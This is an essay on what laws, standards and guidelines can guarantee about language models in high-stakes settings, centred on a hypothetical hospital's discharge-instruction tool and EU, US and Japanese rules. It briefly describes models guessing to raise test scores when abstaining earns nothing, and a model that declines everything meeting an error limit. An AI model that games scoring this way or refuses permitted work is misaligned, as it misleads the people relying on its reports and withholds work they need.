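# Safety and trust requirements for large language models in high-stakes settings: what guidelines can and cannot guarantee

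## What counts as a high-stakes use, and what would a guarantee be?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Hospitals, courts, banks, employers and public agencies now use such programs for work in which a mistake can hurt someone. A use is high-stakes if a wrong output can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, livelihood or rights. Legislators draw their own lists of "high-risk" systems, which do not match that definition exactly. The stakes depend on the use, since the same model can summarise a staff meeting or write out a dose of a blood thinner. Guidelines for these uses include laws, regulators' guidance, technical standards, professional codes and companies' pledges. They differ in legal force, but we can test each one by asking what an organisation's full compliance would tell us about how the system will behave.

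A hypothetical hospital uses a language model to draft medication instructions for patients at discharge. The instructions say which drugs to take, how much, when, and which old prescriptions to stop. The model drafts 50,000 sets of instructions a year, and the hospital will tolerate at most one harmful error per 10,000 sets, or five a year. These numbers will stay fixed. A harmful error is a wrong or missing statement that could injure a patient who followed the instructions.

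Researchers studying similar tasks report error rates far above that limit. Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, asked 62 Brazilian health professionals to prescribe for simulated patients and to judge the instructions that three models wrote for the prescriptions. They found that 15 of GPT-4's instructions (22.7%) could lead to incorrect use of the medicine. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models do better, but discharge planning remains hard for them. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), it was the hardest of four clinical scenarios for every model, with an average score of 57.3%.

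Doctors do not meet the hospital's limit of one in 10,000 either, judging by *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which compared ward records for patients with acute poisoning. Reviewers rated 2 of the 256 physician-written records (0.8%) as potentially very harmful, against 2% and 3.1% for two models. Poisoning cases are harder than most discharges, and a harmful record does not always lead to patient harm. Still, 0.8% is nearly 80 times the limit. Someone at the hospital has to be able to defend the limit it chose.

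### How a language model writes a dose

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers shape these probabilities by first training the model on an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then adjusting its behaviour, often with ratings of its answers (post-training). If a model writes "take one 5 mg tablet", it produces the "5" because training made that token probable given the patient's record and the preceding words. The process doesn't include looking up the dose unless someone adds that step.

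How much a model "understands" while doing this is disputed. Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical computing, argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that a language model has no explicit model of the world, so users should expect frequent failures. They concede that implicit models may emerge from the training text. Language models have improved a great deal since, and the concession now looks closer to the truth than the claim. But certification does not depend on resolving this dispute, because even if a language model contains an accurate picture of how anticoagulants work, the hospital has no established way to check that picture against a requirement. Four other properties add to the difficulty.

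The number of possible inputs has no practical limit. The real discharge summaries used in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues, 2025) averaged 1,437 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of that length has more than 7,000 digits. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to list. Two inputs that mean the same thing can also produce different answers. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), researchers asked a model questions about patients' records in two wordings with the same meaning. In 38 of 1,664 pairs, the model answered one wording correctly and the other incorrectly.

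Outputs also vary from run to run. Some of this variation is deliberate and is controlled by a setting called temperature, which determines how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes many users' requests together in batches of varying size. The batch size changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, which slightly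 changes how the results are rounded, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding determines which one the model picks.

With modified software the laboratory got 1,000 identical texts, but the model ran more slowly. A hospital that rents its model over the internet usually cannot do the same because, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes of such services, users do not control the batching or hardware, and some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0. Repeatability is useful because it lets an investigator reproduce a bad draft, but identical drafts can all contain the same mistake.

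A language model's errors read as fluently as the rest of its output. Output that states something false or unsupported as fact is called a hallucination. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, for example, one of the 50 drafts that researchers audited recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each used that draft to write a note. Five removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in.

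Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to statistics. Suppose one used a freshly pretrained model as a judge that sorts statements into valid and invalid. They prove that, under conditions that pretraining tends to satisfy,

(rate of generated errors) ≳ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements).

Writing only valid statements is thus at least as hard as recognising them. Recognition fails when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise its score and never lower it.

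The theorem does not imply that every finished product must make errors. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes none. A model that declined to draft anything would likewise meet the hospital's error limit of one in 10,000, so a limit on errors needs to be paired with a requirement that the system do its job.

Missing knowledge isn't the main trouble in medicine either. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models, and physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time. Discharge instructions depend on that kind of reasoning to establish which drug replaced which and when the patient should stop the old one. The best model gave hallucination-free answers more than 97% of the time when told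 to reason step by step. Rates have kept falling on some tests. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a November 2026 figure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for one of Google's strongest models. That test used general factual questions, so it doesn't show how often the model would hallucinate in discharge instructions.

The last difficulty is that someone other than the hospital can change the model.

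### The supply chain

Most organisations do not build the models they use. A developer trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products. A provider turns it into a product by writing instructions for it, connecting it to data and adding checks, then puts the product on the market. A deployer, here the hospital, uses the product in its work. One organisation may fill two of these roles. In the project that Reis and colleagues describe, the models came from OpenAI and Meta. Universities and the Brazilian health ministry were building the drafting function into the ministry's record system, which public clinics use for about 1.48 million consultations a day.

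Organizations in this chain share software more easily than they share knowledge. The developer does not know who will read the drafts, and the hospital, which knows its patients, cannot see how the model was trained. A wrong dose may come from the foundation model, the provider's instructions, a search step that fetched the wrong drug leaflet, or the hospital's own records. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that a company that builds on a finished model cannot reduce some hazards by choosing the training data, as it could if it trained its own system.

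Updates make old evidence about a model out of date, sometimes because the model has improved. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers found nearly half of the documented weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, while three, including flattery of the user, had grown stronger. An error rate therefore applies only to one version of a model in one product. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of hospital uses, lists a change of vendor or model among the events that can justify modifying, rolling back or stopping a system.

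### Safety, trustworthiness and trust

People often confuse safety, trustworthiness and trust. A system is safe for a use if it rarely enough causes harm, which for the hospital means no more than one harmful error in 10,000. It is trustworthy if it has a good record and there are good reasons to rely on it. A model that met the limit by luck would have been safe so far, but nobody would have had grounds to rely on it. Trust is people's actual reliance on the system.

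People can trust a model's output more than it deserves, as the physician who left the splint in the note may have done, or less than its measured quality would suggest. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the model. They scored both kinds about equally for correctness, yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. The model's summaries were less complete, so some of that gap may reflect sound judgement.

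Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the security writer Bruce Schneier's distinction between personal and institutional trust. People trust a friend to post a letter because they know the friend, and trust the postal service because rules, management and law constrain it. Chatbots invite personal trust, but they argue that only institutional trust suits a machine. Institutional trust requires a definite standard to hold the machine to.

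### Five kinds of backing for a safety claim

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system meets a requirement. A guarantee is a narrower claim that must be true if its stated assumptions are true. When a provider tells the hospital that the drafts are safe, it may be basing that claim on any of the following.

| Backing | What it consists of | What it entitles the hospital to believe |
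|---|---|---|
| Proof | A derivation from stated assumptions | The property holds in every case the assumptions cover |
| Statistical bound | Error counts from a random sample of real cases | With a stated confidence, the error rate is below a given figure, as long as conditions stay the same |
| Argued case | Claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them | The conclusion is credible, but no more so than its weakest necessary step |
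| Certificate of a process | An auditor's finding that an organisation follows set procedures | The organisation worked in that way when the auditor looked |
| Promise | A provider's word | The provider has committed itself, and may lose money or reputation if it fails |

Only a proof or a statistical bound is a guarantee in the strict sense, and both depend heavily on their assumptions. A proof might establish that a checking program blocks every draft whose dose differs from the doctor's order, but not that the order itself was correct. A statistical bound requires cases drawn at random from actual use and a reliable way of recognising harmful errors. Establishing a limit of one harmful error in 10,000 drafts takes about 30,000 drafts with no such errors. Bloomfield and Rushby state that the usual benchmarking of AI systems is not statistically valid testing.

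An argued case can combine all the other kinds of guarantee, which makes it flexible but can also hide a weak step among strong ones. A certificate describes the organisation, so a certified provider may log every complaint and review its code on schedule while its model still omits one anticoagulant in every thousand drafts. A promise gives the provider a motive to take care, and a contract with penalties strengthens that motive, but neither is evidence about the drafts.

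The lower the failure rate a claim asserts, the more evidence it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance weak if it supports a failure rate of around one in a thousand, modest at one in a million, and strong at one in a billion, which is the level for fatal failures in airliners. They describe these allocations as speculative, and rates per flight hour do not convert easily into rates per document. On their scale, the hospital is asking for assurance between weak and modest.

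### Certification against a specification

Engineers who certify flight-control or nuclear shutdown software do more than test it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, these engineers first identify hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm, and write requirements that remove or reduce them. They then turn the requirements into a specification, an exact statement of what the software must do, and programmers implement it.

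Validation means checking whether meeting the requirements would keep people safe. It needs judgement about the world and can fail even if nobody makes a technical mistake. For example, a hospital that required high average quality would have chosen the wrong requirement. Wang and Wang cite a pilot with 356 model-written clinical notes in which physicians typically changed only 9% of the text, yet 5.3% of notes contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

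In verification, engineers check whether the system meets what they wrote down, and in principle they can do this with perfect accuracy. They have to show that the specification fulfils the requirements, that the program fulfils the specification, and that anything else in the program does no unacceptable harm. Remaining risk is what is left after both exercises. For the hospital, it includes the five harmful errors a year it has chosen to tolerate, any hazard nobody thought of, and the chance that an assumption fails.

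The method depends on being able to trace each part of the program back to a reason. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, observes that engineers can trace any value in a conventional program to the requirement that produced it, but generally can't do this for a parameter in a neural network. If the task has a mathematical definition, as with the ACAS Xu system that keeps aircraft from colliding, engineers can still in principle prove that a trained network satisfies it, though the computation grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Without such a definition, they can try to prove stability, meaning that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged. Stability suits camera images better than prescriptions, where changing "mg" to "mcg" adds only one letter but makes the dose a thousand times smaller, so the output may need to change.

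A language model has no complete specification of its task or its inputs. The standard engineering definition of reliability, however, is the degree to which a system "performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time". *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition from the engineers' association IEEE. The paper leaves bare language models out of its testing scheme because it was unclear how to evaluate their performance. The requirement that everything else in the program be harmless is even harder to meet, because the hospital asked for almost none of what a general-purpose model can do.

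Parts of the hospital's task do allow exact rules. For example, the draft must list every drug on the discharge order, with the ordered dose and frequency, and no others. A conventional program can check this. Nobody has an equally exact rule for whether the instructions are clear to this patient, whether they leave out a warning that matters, or whether a frightened 80-year-old will understand "as needed" the way the doctor meant it.

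## What do general AI rules and standards require?

Neither legislators nor engineers can write a complete specification for a language model. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers almost every industry, therefore sets out how organisations should manage risk but lets them choose nearly all the numerical limits. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the law as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. Apart from outright bans, the law's strictest requirements are for systems classed as "high-risk", and those requirements do not apply yet.

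Some of the duties demand a result, meaning something true of the system's behaviour. Others demand a procedure, meaning something the organisation does.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and the courts. The listed uses include sorting CVs and scoring exams.

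A provider whose system appears in Annex III can still claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

Whether a chatbot counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider states. A chatbot sold for conversation and general office work normally falls outside the high-risk class, even if people ask it serious questions. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* places chatbots in a separate category with transparency duties, chiefly to let people know they are dealing with a machine. But an employer that uses such a chatbot to rank job applicants gives it a high-risk purpose and, under Article 25, takes on the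 provider's duties. The employer would struggle to fulfil them because it has never seen how the developer trained the model. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on these boundaries cover the classification thresholds and the role of human oversight.

Annex III lists software that triages emergency patients, but not software that writes medication instructions, as the hospital's drafting tool does. The tool would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A provider that markets it as a documentation aid can argue that it is not a medical device. If that argument succeeds, none of the duties in Articles 9 to 15 apply, although a wrong dose would do the patient the same harm.

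### What the provider must do

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires the provider to run a risk management system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. The hospital's limit of one harmful error in 10,000 drafts could be one such threshold, but the provider makes the choice and could set it at one in 100.

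Article 9 mostly sets out procedures. The only result it requires is that the remaining, or "residual", risk "is judged to be acceptable", and it sets no numerical threshold for this. The provider makes the judgement first, and an authority may later disagree.

The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". This is looser than an earlier draft, which required reduction as far as possible, but how much looser is unsettled. On a strict reading, the phrase makes no exception for cost, so a provider would have to add any safeguard that works, even an expensive one. A more lenient reading would let the provider stop once the remaining risk was acceptable. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, proposes tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art mitigation, scaled to how severe and how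 uncertain the risk is, but courts and authorities have yet to choose a test.

Article 10 requires the data sets that a provider uses to train and test its system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. This requirement fits language models poorly, because a company that builds on another company's foundation model can usually check only the data it adds and the cases it tests on.

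Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically in logs, a result that an engineer can check with an ordinary test. If a patient's instructions omit an anticoagulant, good logs can help the hospital find the draft and the version of the product that wrote it, but they don't prevent the omission.

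Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, with instructions that describe its limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system "effectively". The overseer must be able to understand what the system can't do, disregard its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Both articles set requirements for the design. Meeting them doesn't establish whether a tired doctor on a busy ward will notice a wrong dose, which is an empirical question.

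Article 15 comes closest to requiring a level of performance. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The law sets no numerical threshold and gives no general method for choosing one, though it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks.

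However, the European Commission's *Article 15* explains that the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Suppose a provider truthfully declares that 98% of drafts contain no harmful error. The tool would still produce 1,000 harmful drafts a year at a hospital that tolerates five. The declaration helps because the hospital can compare it with its own limit before buying. An average quality score would help much less, since it can hide rare, dangerous mistakes.

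Finally, Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is entirely procedural. It must include written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, incident reporting and much else, and name the people accountable for them.

### What the hospital must do

Under Article 26, the hospital, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". A nurse who spots a wrong dose but cannot hold back the document lacks that authority. None of these duties sets a limit on harmful drafts.

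Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if things go wrong. The article sets no level of harm at which they must abandon the plan. It also covers only Annex III uses, so a drafting tool that is high-risk solely as a medical device would not need this assessment, even in a public hospital.

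A 2026 amendment made the duty in Article 4 depend less on results. The article used to require organisations to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. The amended version, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and adds that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A hospital that ran a training course could now have a good case that it had complied, even if half the staff misunderstood the course.

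### The new dates

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the high-risk duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2028 date would apply to the hospital's tool because it is a medical device.

Parliament adopted its position on the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026). Parliament's own announcement also dates its vote to 16 June. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* incorrectly gives the EU's adoption date as 29 May. The regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, entered into force on 27 July.

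Older products get further relief. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A provider that launched a language model product in July 2028 might therefore delay replacing an old foundation model with a more accurate one, because the replacement could count as a significant change and make all the new duties apply.

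The amendments also let the Commission lift particular duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so providers of medical software do not yet know exactly which parts of the Act will apply to them.

### The missing standards

Legislators expected technical standards to specify what words such as "appropriate" require. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU cites it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that the provider does not comply.

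In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard, in July 2026. European Parliament researchers date the publication to October, when the EU cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission's decision to cite the standard in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. The presumption of conformity is therefore available, but only for the quality management duties in Article 17. The other standards were still in development in October.

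The standard changes rather little for the hospital, although CEN-CENELEC declared that it "changes everything". A provider that follows it can show that it has orderly procedures for testing its drafts. An authority must presume that those procedures satisfy the law, but the presumption does not cover the drafts themselves. The standard also applies to every sector, so it could hardly contain an error limit suited to discharge instructions.

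The people who write the remaining standards will greatly influence what the law means in practice. Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft them in a joint committee, which Commission officials attend without drafting. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

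### Was the delay justified?

Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) states that the delay was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. The regulation's preamble adds that many national authorities were not in place and that compliance would have cost more than expected. Without standards, each provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and authorities in 27 countries might have interpreted it differently.

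But people whom AI systems screen for jobs or loans must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections because of a failure they did not cause. The delay also doesn't ensure that the standards will be ready by the first new date, which is now less than a year away. Raposo (2026) criticizes the changes from the other side, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", since the EU has only given itself more time.

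The lack of standards is a good reason to delay some duties but a weak reason to delay others. A provider needs help to work out what accuracy is appropriate. But it can keep logs and tell the hospital how often the system's drafts are wrong without a European standard, so the EU could have let those duties start on time.

### Voluntary frameworks

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "Map" covers the intended use and the people it could affect, "Measure" covers testing, and "Manage" covers the response to the test results.

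NIST lets each organisation choose its acceptable level of risk, but the organisation should then demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed that level. If the hospital set a limit of one harmful error in 10,000 drafts, it would need evidence that the tool meets that limit. As written, this is closer to requiring a result than anything in Article 15. But a hospital that set the limit at one in 100 would be following the framework just as faithfully, and NIST has no power to object.

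NIST also writes profiles, which apply the framework to a technology or a sector. Its generative AI profile, from July 2024, describes twelve risks, including hallucination, which it calls "confabulation", and suggests more than 200 actions. One is to avoid judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests, which is sound advice for a hospital whose supplier advertises a high score on a medical exam. In April 2026 NIST began work on a profile for critical infrastructure. The US government counts healthcare as critical infrastructure, so the profile may matter to hospitals, but it too will be voluntary.

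ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. An organisation that adopts it must set a policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. It must also consider a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out. One control covers how the organisation verifies and validates its systems, but the organisation writes the criteria. Outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets the standard. The certificate applies to its processes, although customers sometimes take it as a sign that the product works.

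An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management the Act requires, so it requested a new standard. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the European standard means compliance.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first issued in April 2024, are also voluntary. They set out ten principles, including safety, fairness, transparency and accountability, and explain what these mean for companies that develop AI, provide it or use it in their business. A hospital would belong to the last group and should use a system within the scope its provider intended. Each company decides how much to do in proportion to the risk. The ministries can easily revise the guidelines as the technology changes, but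 a company could follow all ten principles in good faith without counting the errors its AI systems make.

These documents differ a great deal in legal force and much less in what they demand of measured performance.

| Document | Binding? | Demands on process | Demands on measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider duties (Articles 9–15 and 17) | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Manage risk, govern data, document, test, run a quality management system | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider must declare; test thresholds that the provider sets |
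| EU AI Act, deployer duties (Articles 26 and 27) | Yes, from the same dates | Follow instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor; some deployers must assess effects on rights | None |
| EN 18286:2026 | No, but following it gives a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers | Run a quality management system that serves compliance with the Act | No error limit |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Govern, map, measure and manage risk | Show that remaining risk is within a limit the organisation sets |
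| NIST generative AI profile | No | More than 200 suggested actions on twelve risks | Suggests tests, but no pass mark |
| NIST critical-infrastructure profile | No; work began in April 2026 | Still to be settled | Still to be settled |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | Run and audit an AI management system | Criteria that the organisation writes |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | No | Apply ten principles in proportion to risk | No error limit |

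## What do regulators of medicine, finance, law and emergency services ask for?

The general AI rules in Europe, the United States and Japan mostly let the organisations that build and use AI choose their own error limits. Regulators of medicine and banking could set stricter limits because they know what a serious mistake in their field looks like, but American and British regulators have not yet set any for language models. They have done more to establish who is responsible for a wrong output and what that person or company must check beforehand.

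### When software counts as a medical device

A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States must often first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Software that isn't a device escapes this review. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software, which helps clinicians decide what to do, from the legal definition of a device. The agency explains how it reads that exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

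1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not primarily rely on the software.

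The criteria are law, while the FDA's explanations of them are recommendations. The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that interprets the stream is a device. A language model that processes only the text of a patient's record will usually meet both criteria.

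The third criterion depends on who receives the output and how directive it is. Software is a device if it makes recommendations to patients or their carers, or if it gives a doctor a specific directive instead of options to consider. But when only one option is clinically appropriate, such as a single antibiotic, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that recommends only that option, provided the software meets the other criteria.

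To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, and on what data. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review this information and is more prone to automation bias.

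In two of the FDA's examples, this clause determines whether a program is a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a doctor. The one for cancer drugs is not a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The one for depression does neither, so it is a device, even if its rankings are just as good.

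The clause is hard to apply to language models. A model can cite the laboratory result and the guideline passage that support its recommendation, so a doctor can check whether the recommendation is well supported. But the explanation a model writes may not match the computation that produced its answer, so the doctor may still not know how the model arrived at it.

The hospital's drafting tool has a good chance of avoiding FDA review if a doctor checks every draft. The FDA's examples of software that isn't a device include a program that gathers "possible post-operative care instructions, medication needs, and follow-up instructions" to help a professional assemble discharge papers, and the provider can argue that its tool does much the same. The tool would be a device, however, if it sent the same drafts straight to patients' phones.

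The FDA, like the EU's AI Act, classifies software by its intended use, the purpose its company states, so it can classify software before anyone has used it. The fourth of the FDA's criteria likewise concerns whether a doctor *could* review the basis for a recommendation. But a general-purpose chatbot may recommend a drug to a doctor who asks, and researchers have tested whether instructions can keep models within the FDA's criteria. None of the four criteria sets a required level of accuracy.

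Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lawyers at the firm Covington were less impressed, noting in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency kept many of its existing policies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) object in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA took the unusual step of making more than minor changes without asking for public comment.

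### A licensing exam for devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments on its next step. The paper covers devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content. It is neither final nor draft guidance. The agency states on the paper's web page that it is not proposing any change of policy, and it leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

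Device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA is considering a new approach because it is concerned that the range for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts the functions of a device along two axes. The first measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The second measures how independently the software acts, and it has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. Lenz compares the axes to the severity and probability of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management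 for medical devices. A wrong output is more likely to reach the patient when there is less supervision.

A score for the risk of future heart disease ranks low on the independence axis, and an instruction to go to the emergency department ranks higher. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes harder cases, such as a chatbot that begins with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation goes on. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than the same software for clinicians, since patients may be less able to recognise a bad answer. The hospital's tool would probably rank high for consequences, because a wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill. Its rank for independence would depend on what the doctor does with the draft.

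The FDA's "competency-based" approach to evaluating devices before sale is inspired by how doctors are trained and licensed. It has two stages. The first, benchmarking, uses reusable tests to measure clinical knowledge, analysis, communication, safe behaviour and how well performance carries over to new situations. In the second, clinical confirmation, the company checks the device under more realistic conditions. It might run the device on past patients' data, have clinicians judge its answers, carry out a prospective clinical study, or use shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside real care but nobody acts on its output.

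The company would have to test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it. A high score for the underlying foundation model would not be enough. Testing the product is better than relying on the model's exam results because errors can enter anywhere in the supply chain.

Shadow deployment would suit the hospital well. At its volume, the hospital would take a little over seven months to collect the 30,000 error-free drafts needed to meet its limit. Clinicians would have to read every draft closely enough to catch the errors. The FDA has not proposed a sample size or a pass mark, and it asked commenters how to choose the sample size.

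Engineers normally derive a device's acceptance criteria from its design requirements, but Lenz points out that the paper doesn't discuss how a company should write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz says the FDA arguably should have addressed this before risk and testing. A licensing exam has the same limitation, because someone must first decide what a competent answer is.

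To partly address the secrecy of foundation models, the FDA also suggested that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency. Companies that build devices on a model could then refer to its file in their own applications without seeing the contents. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. Hospitals would benefit only indirectly, because the FDA would have better information when it reviews devices.

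### What the commenters disagreed about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Patients, care providers and device companies all responded (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

There is a dispute over who should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. This argument is strong for defects that only the maker can find, such as a gap in the training data, but weaker for errors that come from a hospital's own records or from staff using the tool for an unintended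 purpose. The FDA could not settle the whole dispute, because it regulates products and state courts decide most malpractice claims.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks for objective criteria and worked examples because two companies could otherwise place similar devices differently. It wants the axes to inform how much evidence a company needs, but not to determine a device's legal class. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would tempt companies to design around them instead of reducing risk.

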